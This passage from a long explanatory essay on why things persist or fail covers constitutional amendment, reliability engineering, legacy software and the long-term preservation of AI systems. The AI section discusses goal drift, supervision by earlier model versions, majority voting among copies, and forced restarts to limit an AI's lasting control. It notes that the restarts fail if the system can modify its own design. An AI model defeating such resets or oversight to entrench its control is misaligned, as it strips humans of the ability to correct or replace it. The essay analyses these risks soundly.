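They therefore expected constitutions to last longer if they were easy to amend. To test this, they estimated how often a constitution's procedures would produce amendments under average conditions, rather than counting actual amendments, because the same political pressures can cause both amendment and replacement. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. These chances correspond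 to average hazards of 0.7% and 4.1% a year, nearly a sixfold difference.

Norway's constitution, which turned 200 in 2014, fits the pattern. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted a century by then, and Ginsburg and Melton attributed the survival of Norway's to how easy it was to change, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). But countries choose their amendment procedures, and a society with little conflict may be more willing to choose flexible ones. Part of the sixfold difference could therefore come from the lack of conflict rather than the procedure.

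Inclusion was less consistently linked to survival. Constitutions approved by referendum or by an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum often gives voters no real choice. Elkins and colleagues found only marginal support for the idea that constitutions written during a move towards democracy last longer.

They found that longer constitutions lasted slightly longer, although they had expected detailed ones to be less adaptable and shorter-lived. Constitutions that allowed judicial review also lasted longer, perhaps because judges can reinterpret an old text to suit new conditions.

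### When a changed constitution is still the same one

Amending a constitution can keep it in force while removing the rule that people cared about. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he replaced it in 1937. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina instead obtained amendments that allowed their re-election, and those constitutions stayed in force.

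Elkins and colleagues count a constitutional change as an amendment if the people making it followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and otherwise as a replacement. By this test, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because its drafters ignored the procedure in the Articles.

The test usually matches the size of the change. Across 92 features of the text, a constitution correlates at 0.98 with its earlier version after a year with amendments, while a replacement correlates at 0.53 with its predecessor. But if each round of amendment reduced the correlation by the same proportion, about 31 rounds would change a constitution as much as one replacement does.

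Some countries do not fit the test. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution several times through the formal amendment procedure, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy with substantial amendments. Someone studying legal continuity would count one constitution across a transition that someone studying who held power would record as a major break.

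States raise the same problem. According to the University of Exeter's account of the MOROS study, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. A historian might count such a reinvention as the end of one state and the start of another, as MOROS does with Rome. If states need to reinvent themselves more often as they age, counting this way could make the hazard appear to rise even when the society and much of its government continue.

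For a person who depends on one clause of a constitution, the relevant hazard is the chance that the clause is lost, either by amendment or because the whole constitution is replaced or suspended. If replacement or suspension always removes the clause, it adds 0.7% a year to the clause's hazard in the easily amended constitutions above and 4.1% in the rigid ones. The clause is safer in an easily amended constitution unless the yearly risk of an amendment removing it is at least 3.4 percentage points higher there. The difference may easily stay below that level for a popular clause, but it may not for a term limit that every president wants to abolish.

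## Wear, repair and whether maintained AI systems can avoid ageing

Amendments can keep a constitution in force for a century or more, and replacing worn parts similarly prolongs a machine's life. Reliability engineers have worked out how such repairs affect the hazard rate of the whole machine, and their results also apply to AI systems. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that encode what it has learned. Its owner can copy the file exactly and move it to new hardware when the old hardware fails.

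### The bathtub curve

Engineers often draw a machine's failure rate by age as a bathtub-shaped curve, which starts high, drops to a long level stretch and climbs again at the end. *Failure probability curves*, from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, explains that this shape is the sum of three simpler curves: a falling hazard from manufacturing defects, a constant one from accidents and a rising one from wear.

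Suppose defects add 8 percentage points to a new pump's yearly hazard, an amount that halves every year. Accidents add 2 points at every age. Wear adds 0.1 points at first and doubles every two years. The total starts at about 10% a year, falls to 2.8% around year 5, then climbs to 5% by year 10 and 20% by year 15.

The early fall is mostly sorting of defective pumps from sound ones, while the later rise is true age dependence.

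### How often machines follow it

In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines found six patterns in how the failure rates of aircraft parts changed with age. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) lists the percentage of parts that fit each pattern alongside the percentages from two later studies, one of Swedish aircraft and one of US Navy equipment.

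| Failure rate with age | United Airlines, 1968 data | Sweden, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Level or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Gradual rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a level rate | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Level at all ages | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then level or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

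The percentages are shares of part types, so a type that fails often counts the same as one that rarely fails. Very few types followed the full bathtub curve. In the airline's data, 89% had no wear-out stage, according to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a trade guide.

These figures don't prove that most parts would never wear out, because the curves cover only the ages that parts reached. If mechanics remove a part for overhaul after 5,000 hours, its record cannot show wear that would have begun at 8,000. United was lengthening the time between overhauls when it built the curves, which let it observe older parts.

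Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* gives two reasons why the Navy's results differ. Seawater corrodes equipment, which helps explain why 20% of the Navy's types of part wore out. The Navy also tests ships thoroughly before they enter service, so many defective parts fail before the records begin. This left truncation partly explains the low share of parts with early failures.

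Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, question the curve's initial decline. They show that a real product's hazard is unlikely to fall right from age zero. Even a defective part usually takes some time to fail, so the hazard may start low, climb to an early peak and then decline. This matters to manufacturers who run products in the factory to make the defective ones fail before sale. If they stop before the peak, they use up some of the product's safest hours and deliver it while its risk is rising.

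Researchers have also found a partial bathtub curve in the reigns of Roman emperors. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier model by Saleh of the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius I, 43 of whom died violently. In Saleh's model, the risk of violent death falls for about 11 years, rises until year 15 and then falls again. In Ramos and colleagues' own model, the risk falls until year 13, jumps and then falls again.

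This is weak evidence that emperors wore out. The component of Saleh's model that produces the rise has 12% of the weight, equivalent to eight or nine emperors. Ramos and colleagues also object that Saleh counted natural deaths as violent ones instead of treating those reigns as right-censored. They estimate that about a quarter of the emperors would never have died violently.

### What a repair does to age

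*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes two extreme kinds of repair. A perfect repair makes the system as good as new, as replacing it would. A minimal repair gets the system working again but leaves its hazard rate where it was just before the failure, as when a mechanic changes one small part in an old engine.

Most real repairs neither make a system as good as new nor leave its hazard unchanged. Engineers describe a repaired system by its virtual age, the age of a never-failed system with the same hazard. *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) models each repair as multiplying the virtual age by a factor q. If a machine's yearly hazard is one percentage point for each year of virtual age and it first fails after ten years, a repair with q = 0.5 lowers its virtual age to five years and its yearly hazard from 10% to 5%.

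| Repair | q | Virtual age afterwards | Hazard per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Partial | 0.5 | 5 | 5% |
| Minimal | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Harmful | 1.2 | 12 | 12% |

Making a system younger does not always make it safer. Lindqvist notes that if the hazard is constant, reducing a system's virtual age does not change its failure rate. If the hazard follows a bathtub curve, a new system is not in its best condition, so *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) defines a perfect repair as one that takes the system to the point where early failures have ended.

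For example, the pump's hazard at year 12 is 8.4% a year. A new pump would start at 10%, so replacing the old one would briefly raise the risk. Restoring the old pump to its condition at year 5 would cut the risk to 2.8%. NASA similarly warns that scheduled overhauls can raise the failure rate of a complex machine that was running steadily, by bringing back early failures.

### Parts of different ages

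A large system can stop ageing even if all its parts wear out. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, review a theorem Drenick published in 1960 about a system that stops whenever any part fails and restarts as soon as someone replaces that part. The system's failures approach a constant rate if it has very many parts, they fail independently, none causes a large share of the failures and their ages have had time to mix. To calculate that rate, divide one by each part's average life and add the results.

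Suppose a system starts with 1,000 new parts whose lives average ten years, with a standard deviation of three. The system fails about 33 times a year at year 5 and 139 times a year at year 10, when most of the original parts are wearing out. The rate drops to 81 at year 15, because many parts are now young, and rises to 107 at year 20. Each round of replacement spreads the parts' ages further, until the rate settles at 100 a year and the system's age no longer helps to predict its next failure.

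Telephone engineers had long assumed something similar about calls. Each subscriber may ring at irregular times, but an exchange serving thousands of them receives calls at a steady average rate.

The theorem strictly requires infinitely many parts. In Collins and Huzurbazar's simulations, ten parts were enough for a nearly constant failure rate when their lifetimes followed similar curves, but more were needed when the curves differed. They also simulated 1,000 pipe elements of a nuclear power plant, and the failure rate was again close to constant.

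A more serious limit is that equipment often does not last long enough to reach the steady state, as *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* notes. A data centre that has replaced its chips one by one for decades should have a nearly constant rate of chip failure. One that installs 10,000 identical chips in the same month, and replaces them all together a few years later, will repeat the same cycle of early failures and wear.

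A constant failure rate can also be high. The imaginary system fails about every four days, and it lasts only because each failure can be repaired. The most important failure for a stored AI system is the loss of every copy, which cannot be repaired.

### Five copies of an AI system

Suppose an organisation keeps five copies of an AI system in different places. Each copy has a 1% chance of loss every month, whatever its age, and the losses are independent. If nobody replaces lost copies, the risk of losing the whole system rises over time.

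| Months since the start | Chance that all five are gone | Risk of total loss in the next month, if any remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 12 | 0.002% | 0.0009% |
| 60 | 1.9% | 0.12% |
| 120 | 17% | 0.44% |
| 240 | 63% | 0.82% |

No copy wears out, but the set ages because it loses spares over time. Its monthly risk of failure eventually approaches 1%, the risk for a single remaining copy.

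The extra copies also add less life than their number suggests. The median life is about 6 years for one copy and 17 for five together. About one single copy in a hundred lasts at least 6.6 times the median, while one set of five in a hundred lasts at least three times its own median. Finkelstein and Vaupel prove more generally, in *The relative tail of longevity and the mean remaining lifetime*, that redundancy and repair make very long lives rarer relative to the average, while differences between individuals make them more common.

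If the organisation instead replaces every lost copy at the end of each month, the system is lost only if all five copies disappear in the same month. The chance of that is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. Replacement keeps this monthly risk constant, whereas without it the risk would rise as copies were lost. Over a century, the risk of total loss is about one in eight million.

Restoration depends on somebody noticing what has been lost. A backup that nobody uses can vanish without any visible effect, so engineers schedule inspections to find hidden failures. If the organisation checked its copies once a year instead of once a month, its annual risk of losing them all would be about 16,000 times as high, though still only 0.002%. If it checked once every ten years, the risk would be 17% per decade.

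The calculation changes if one event can destroy all the copies at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A faulty update might reach every site, or an attacker might steal a password that controls them all. Suppose the risk of such an event is 0.01% a month. That is a million times the risk of losing all five copies separately, so it accounts for almost all the danger. It adds up to an 11% chance of total loss over a century, and doubling the number of copies to ten would not reduce it.

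This risk also does not fall with age unless someone removes its causes. The organisation would learn little about it from a long record of safety, because a system with a 0.01% monthly risk of loss has a 99% chance of surviving its first hundred months. The organisation would need about 30,000 months, or 2,500 years, without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 0.01% a month.

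*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes spreading copies of an AI system around the world and replacing them one at a time, so that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy them all. Distance protects the copies against earthquakes and fires, but less against mistakes in maintenance, because a program that can restore every copy can also overwrite them all.

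### Correcting digital errors

A copy can also change without disappearing, and the simplest way to find the error is to compare copies. If one of three copies of a file has a different digit, the owner can restore the value the other two share. When each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies, 0.001% with five and 0.00003% with seven. Five copies protect much less against alteration than against loss, because errors in three copies can make the majority wrong, while one surviving copy is enough to replace four lost ones.

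Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with advanced AI could use digital error correction to preserve a detailed statement of its goals for millions or even billions of years. It could store and send data using error-correcting codes, which need far less extra space than complete copies. It could also split calculations into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer, so that errors cannot build up from one step to the next.

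To keep the overall chance of error the same, the number of repetitions of each step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion therefore requires about twice as many repetitions of each step. The method also needs digital values, because two machines can agree exactly on a digit but may always differ slightly on a continuous measurement.

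All these methods assume that errors are at least partly independent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the data inside it, no matter how they are encoded.

Even small faults can occur together. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, for three million simulator-hours. Some faults changed several bits at once, and errors clustered among calculations that the chip performs as a group. Repeating a calculation on the same faulty chip could therefore produce the same wrong answer twice. Running each repetition on a different machine, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, avoids this problem unless the machines share a design fault.

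### Hardware that fails silently

A chip can return a wrong answer without any error signal, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists manufacturing defects and ageing components among its causes, which correspond to the high failure rates at the start and end of the bathtub curve. According to the paper, these errors can also bypass the error-correcting codes built into the hardware.

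Silent data corruption is very rare on any one chip but can be routine in a large system. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, note that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training a language model on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one for every 400 years of a single chip's operation. They also cite Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

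To measure the effects of faulty hardware, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They trained the same models on both, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from faulty hardware. Some of the 15 had passed their tests at first and begun to fail only after use, which is direct evidence that hardware can deteriorate in service.

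In the first experiment, three machines made no errors, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. The effect on each training step was usually small. At worst, the errors were about 5% of the size of the correct adjustment to the weights.

Small errors still accumulated. The models trained on faulty machines ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, although their overall scores during training stayed close. When Ma and colleagues gave existing models further training, most faulty machines produced models that performed about as well as those from healthy machines. On some machines, however, the model's errors suddenly jumped, and in some cases its weights were ruined.

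*LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines permanent chip defects, which can keep disturbing the weights throughout a training run of weeks or months. The usual remedy is to pause training, find the faulty chip and return to an earlier saved version of the model. This repairs the model only if that version was saved before the fault began.

These results concern models in training. A finished model is easier to protect, because its owner can compare the stored file with a verified copy and replace it if they differ. But if an error entered the weights during training, every later copy will contain it, and error correction will preserve it.

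### Preserving conduct

Many useful AI systems have to learn as they work, and this learning can change their behaviour even if their weights are copied perfectly. Error correction cannot prevent this, because it protects against faults in processing and here the processing is correct.

How much a system's goals would drift depends on how it stores them. If the goals sat in a separate file, the system could learn new facts without altering its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and that the values of AI systems may be too. New experience could then change a system's goals along with its knowledge. A goal can also shift if the concepts behind it change. For example, a system told to protect democracy may come to understand "democracy" differently.

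The simplest remedy is to reset the system regularly to a version that people have tested. In the engineers' terms, a reset is a perfect repair that returns the virtual age to zero. Suppose the chance of serious drift is 0.1% in the first month after a reset, 0.2% in the second and so on. With monthly resets, the chance of at least one episode in ten years is about 11%, and each episode lasts less than a month. Without resets, drift is almost certain over the same period. If the chance of drift were the same every month, resets would not make it rarer, but they would still end each episode.

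A reset also erases what the system has learned, which makes it impractical for long projects. For these, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having less experienced versions supervise the experienced one. The institution could also run the original version, explain the situation to it and ask whether it agrees with a decision. If the original objects strongly to an accurate summary of what its successor wants, the successor may have drifted.

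A successor may disagree with the original because it has learned something important, rather than because it has drifted. To judge fairly, the original has to learn the same facts, and learning them might change its goals too. Engineers can test a chip by comparing its output with an answer they already know to be right, but a new moral or political dilemma has no known right answer to compare against.

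The institution could also put the question to many copies, each briefed differently, and follow the majority. If each of five copies has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that most of them have is about 0.9%. But if half of that 10% comes from a cause that affects all five, such as a misleading report or a flaw in their original training, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time. Shared drift of this sort is another kind of common-cause failure, and voting does not correct it.

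Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are less sure of this than of their argument about storing information, and acknowledge that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. The hardware studies don't show whether they are right, because those studies measure faulty calculations, not changes in the goals of a system that calculates correctly.

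Resets can also be used to make a system less durable. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts that digital error correction could make an AI system's control over some part of society very stable. It proposes building in compulsory restarts or a limited lifespan, so that the system would periodically lose control and others could replace it. The group concedes that this would fail if the system could modify its own design.

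### An unchanged system in a changing world

A system that stopped learning would avoid this kind of drift, but it would gradually fit the world less well. Its advice might rely on repealed laws or outdated prices, even if its weights were stored without error. This resembles obsolescence in organisations rather than senescence. Resets can remove what a system has accumulated, but they also return it to a version made for an earlier time.

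A maintained AI system therefore has two ages, like an American commune founded on an old template. Its operators can keep the time since its last reset short, but the time since its original training keeps growing.

A frozen model's knowledge probably decays fastest at first. If it follows the same pattern as facts in knowledge graphs, its newest facts should go out of date sooner than those that had already been true for decades. How much this matters depends on the job. A system that checks signatures against a fixed rule might work for a very long time without retraining, but one that advises on tax law would need retraining after the next budget.

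*AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme solution, in which an institution powerful enough to control the world halts technological and social change so that its systems never face an unfamiliar situation. The institution could then lack the technology to survive a danger it had not foreseen.

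## Why old software and digital standards persist, and what ends them

Software can stay in use for decades after it stops meeting its users' needs well. Banks and governments still run programs from the 1960s and 1970s that few people would choose today, partly because other programs have come to depend on them. Every program that exchanges data with an old system has to change when that system is replaced, so each new connection makes replacement more expensive.

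### How dependence accumulates

Suppose a bank installs a payment system, and a better design appears soon after. Keeping the old system costs an extra $1 million in the first year, and that extra cost rises by $50,000 every year. Replacing it would cost $5 million plus $1 million for each connected program, and two more programs connect every year.

| Age of system | Extra running cost per year | Cost of replacement | Years of savings needed to pay for it |
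|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 million | $5 million | 5 |
| 10 | $1.5 million | $25 million | 17 |
| 20 | $2.0 million | $45 million | 23 |
| 30 | $2.5 million | $65 million | 26 |

The system gets worse every year, but the case for replacing it gets weaker, so its hazard of removal should fall with age. This would be true age dependence, although age itself is not the cause. If programs stopped connecting to it at year 20, the replacement cost would stay at $45 million while the running cost kept rising. By year 40 the bank would need only 15 years of savings to pay for a new system, and the hazard should be rising.

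Owners often can't see how much depends on a system. *Strong Dependencies between Software Components* (2009) examines Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of software packages. Few packages listed gcc-4.3-base as a requirement, but many relied on it indirectly, so removing it shortly before a release would have been a serious mistake.

### COBOL in banks and government

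COBOL is a programming language for business data that dates from around 1960. Nearly 40% of the world's banks still rely on it, according to an OpenAI figure in 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). Nordqvist's *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (2026) attributes its survival to the decades of business rules and data links around the code. A program may round interest in a particular way because of a forgotten court case, and a replacement has to do the same or customers' balances will change. Banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

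The US government has similar systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 of these systems and picked out the 11 that most need modernising. They are 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41, according to *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). Eight use outdated programming languages and seven have known security flaws.

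We can't estimate the hazard from these ages, because the list contains only survivors. GAO's earlier list is more useful, because GAO named ten systems in June 2019 and then followed them. Those ten cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three, which implies a hazard of about 6% a year. With only three events, the data are compatible with a yearly hazard anywhere from roughly 1% to 18%. Even so, 6% is low for systems that auditors had identified as the most urgent to replace.

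Sorting also explains part of COBOL's reputation for permanence, because people see the fifty-year-old payment systems that are still running but not the ones that failed. A comment under Shape of Code's *Source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020) mentions many banking systems that lasted only a year or two, or never went live.

### IPv4 and IPv6

A bank can replace its own COBOL system whenever it is willing to pay, but replacing Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), the addressing system the internet has used since 1983, requires millions of separate networks to agree.

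IPv4 has too few addresses. Huston (2025) recounts in *How We Measure* that by 1990 engineers expected one important block of addresses to run out in 1994. They postponed the shortage by changing how networks divide up addresses, and designed a successor, IPv6, with far more addresses. But the two versions are not directly compatible, so a network that switched entirely to IPv6 would lose contact with everyone using only IPv4.

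The share of users reaching Google over IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026, 18 years after Google's records began (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). Other measures are lower. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts adoption at 42% and shows that it has followed very different paths in countries such as India and Saudi Arabia (APNIC, 2026, *Google hits 50% IPv6*). The network engineer Bush objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube (Bush, 2026, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*). IPv6 carried only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect to each other.

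All these figures measure IPv6 adoption, but most networks that adopt IPv6 keep running IPv4 as well, so the figures don't show how quickly IPv4 is being removed. If 99.9% of all networks supported IPv6, a company that needed to reach 1,000 independent partners would still face a 63% chance that at least one had only IPv4. IPv4's hazard rate may therefore stay close to zero until IPv6 adoption is almost complete, and then rise quickly.

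Official guidance has reinforced this. Huston (2026), in *Measuring DNS over IPv6*, describes a 2004 recommendation that operators keep IPv4 access to every part of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into addresses. This was sensible for each operator, but it also gave everyone a reason to keep IPv4.

Formal standards can end much sooner. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, a survival study of published standards, found shorter lifetimes where technology changed faster and where a successor document existed. But people can keep using a technology after a standards body withdraws the document describing it. IPv4 is still in use, although it has had a successor since the 1990s.

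### Survival of packages and projects

Studies of open-source software give better evidence on hazard rates. Shape of Code's *Debian has cast iron rules for package growth & death* (2015) treats a package as ended when it disappears from a later Debian release. Half of the packages were gone within about 11 years. Most survived their first two releases, and then about 10% were removed at once. After that, younger packages were somewhat more likely to be removed than older ones. The post converts the 11-year half-life to an annual removal rate of about 9%, but the correct figure is about 6%.

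Other researchers measure when development ends. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), 315 of 1,932 popular projects, or 16%, were abandoned, but new core developers revived 128 of them. If revived projects are excluded, the share falls to about 10%. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) counts a project as abandoned if nobody changed its code in the last six months of observation. That rule can overstate failure, because some inactive projects are finished or paused.

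Valiev, Vasilescu and Herbsleb tested the effect of dependents more directly in *Ecosystem-Level Determinants of Sustained Activity in Open-Source Projects* (2018). They followed 46,547 Python packages until development stopped or nearly stopped, which they call dormancy. After the first six months, packages with more dependents had a lower hazard of dormancy (hazard ratio 0.89). During the first six months, however, they had higher odds of dormancy, by a factor of 1.6. The researchers suggest that many packages with early dependents are small tools that a developer has split off from a larger project, and that soon need no more work.

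Indirect dependents did not lower the hazard, which was higher for packages in more central positions in the dependency network (hazard ratio 1.27). Some of these packages may have been finished, while others may have needed more maintenance than their developers could supply. The second possibility is worrying because, as Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) argue in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, neglect of a central package can affect many others.

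The study therefore gives mixed support to the idea that dependents attract maintenance. It doesn't test whether dependents prevent a package's removal, because thousands of programs can still use a dormant package.

### Lifetimes of lines of code

Spinellis and colleagues, in *Software evolution*, followed individual lines of code in 89 projects. They counted a line as ended when a developer deleted it or changed anything in it other than spacing. In the typical project, half the lines had ended after about 2.4 years. The hazard fell with age in every project. At the median Weibull shape of 0.52, a line twice as old as another was about 28% less likely to end in the next short interval. The sample included only projects with at least ten years of history and nearly continuous activity, so these results are weak evidence about code in projects that failed.

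The measured lifespan of code depends heavily on what counts as the end of a line. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 projects. Half the lines were gone within 1.3 years when moving or rewriting a line counted as its end, and within 3.0 years when only deletion counted.

In a correction to *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), Gurov reports that a line of code's risk of deletion falls steadily with age, with no threshold. Gurov withdraws an earlier claim that a "stabilize-or-die" phase ended at about 96 days, after which surviving lines seemed safer. The 96-day figure was the median life of lines already deleted, so it left out every line still in use.

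Sorting accounts for some of this fall. Projects near the top of Gurov's range deleted code at 12.5 times the rate of projects near the bottom, so old lines come disproportionately from projects that delete little. Spinellis and colleagues fitted each project separately, so differences between projects cannot explain their result, but sorting can also happen within a project. In Gurov's data, 45% of deletions removed a whole file, and lines added together were usually deleted together. An old line may have survived because it belongs to a part of the program nobody has wanted to remove.

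Spinellis and colleagues suggest instead that old lines acquire a "don't touch" status because developers are wary of changing code that works. In support, they found that developers who removed older lines tended to have more experience. They also note that more of a program may come to depend on a line as the line ages. A survival curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Lehman's laws

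Most software in use has to keep changing. The computer scientist Meir Lehman began studying this in the late 1960s and eventually proposed eight laws of software evolution. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) sets out and tests these laws.

The laws cover programs that model some part of the real world, such as a payroll system. They don't apply to a program with a fixed specification, such as one that sorts numbers, which can stay as it is once it is correct. Under the first law, a program that models the real world becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Under the second, each change makes it more complex and harder to change again, unless someone works to simplify it. The program must also keep gaining functions to satisfy its users, and its quality will appear to decline if its developers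 don't keep up with changes around it. Other laws hold that the rate of work stays roughly constant and that developers' need to remain familiar with the program limits its growth. The remaining two describe development as a system of feedback.

The first two laws together imply that maintaining a program to keep it useful also makes it harder to understand, and so harder to replace. But complexity also raises running costs, which strengthens the case for replacement. So we can't tell from the laws alone whether the hazard rises or falls with age.

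Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues tested them on glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux systems use. Developers changed it continually from 1991 to 2011, as the first law predicts. The typical file grew until about 1998 and then stopped, which could mean that the second law failed or that the developers worked to keep complexity down. Near the end of the period the library itself stopped growing, contrary to the law of continuing growth. According to *On Package Freshness in Linux Distributions* (2020), new versions of packages bring security patches but can introduce bugs and incompatibilities, so the people who assemble Linux systems have to weigh stability against being up to date.

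Small additions accumulate in security software. Users add exceptions to its detection rules so that it ignores activity that has caused false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) followed 1,584 of these exceptions and recorded the removal of only 203. That count may be too high, because the method also records a removal when someone withdraws a different exception from the same rule. An exception that is no longer needed can hide a real attack, so a rule may become less effective while it remains in use.

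### Interfaces and the code behind them

An interface, the set of rules by which one program uses another, can last much longer than any code that implements it. By 1992 the glibc library provided all the functions in two standards from 1989 and 1990. Developers have since rewritten much of the library, but programs that follow those standards can keep working because they depend on what the functions do and seldom on how they do it.

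The interface is therefore the part best protected by other programs' and users' reliance on it. Half the lines of code in Gurov's projects were gone within three years, but they could be replaced without disrupting any other program. Companies have likewise replaced their network equipment many times without abandoning IPv4. Whether an arrangement has ended depends on which part of it one tracks, as with an amended constitution.

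When a bank translates a COBOL program into a newer language, it retires the old code, but the business rules survive if the new program calculates every balance in the same way. They may last longer than they would have in COBOL, because more programmers can maintain them.

### What ends old systems

Several pressures grow as a system ages. Programmers who understand it retire, and GAO warns that few people can still maintain the Treasury's COBOL systems, one of which is 59 years old. Suppliers stop supporting old products. Four of the 11 systems on GAO's list have unsupported hardware or software, and the Environmental Protection Agency's system has security flaws that the agency can't fix without modernising it. These pressures resemble obsolescence in organisations, and they can eventually outweigh the protection a system gets from whatever depends on it.

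An authority can also set a deadline for retiring a standard. SHA-1, a method from 1995, produces a short fingerprint of a file so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. In 2017 researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which showed that forgery was possible. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it would retire SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 13 years after the researchers' result. The delay reflects how many systems relied on SHA-1, but a fixed date gives all their owners a reason to act together, which IPv4's users have never had. A bill from April 2026 would require US federal agencies to list their old systems and make five-year plans to update or retire them, according to CGI (2026), a company that sells modernisation services.

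Other risks arrive at times unrelated to a system's age. By mid-November 2026 the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but at that rate the number they exploit has also more than doubled.

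Fixes have not kept pace with AI's discovery of software flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* in Infosecurity Magazine. A flaw in a supported program usually leads to an update, and the program stays in use. If nobody can update the program, its owner has to accept the risk or replace it. These discoveries could therefore raise the hazard rate of unsupported systems far more than that of supported ones.

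A weakness in cryptography could affect even more systems at once. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. If a widely used method failed, every system that relied on it would be exposed on the same day, whether it was one year old or forty. A system would be more likely to remain in use if its owners could easily substitute another method.

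### Whether AI makes replacement cheap

AI could remove much of this protection by making replacement cheaper. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models are substantially better at handling COBOL and other old languages. The network equipment company Cisco plans to replace nearly all its old code within two years and has set no limit on AI spending for the project, according to PYMNTS.

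Translating the code is only part of the job. Smith stresses that the new program must also preserve the business logic, the precision of the arithmetic and how the system behaves in daily use. In the payment-system example, replacement at year 30 costs $65 million. If translation makes up 30% of that cost and AI cuts that share by 80%, the total falls only to about $49 million, and the bank still needs 20 years of savings to pay for it. If AI cuts the whole cost by 80%, including testing and changes to the connected programs, the total falls to $13 million and the bank needs about five years, as it did when the system was new.

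Which case is closer to reality depends mainly on testing. AI can write tests and compare the outputs of the old and new programs over millions of past transactions, so the cost of checking should fall too. But rare situations may not appear in those transactions, and 24matins reports that migrations still need expert supervision. IBM released a product for modernising COBOL gradually in September 2026, which Nordqvist takes as a sign that the market is moving away from replacing whole systems at once.

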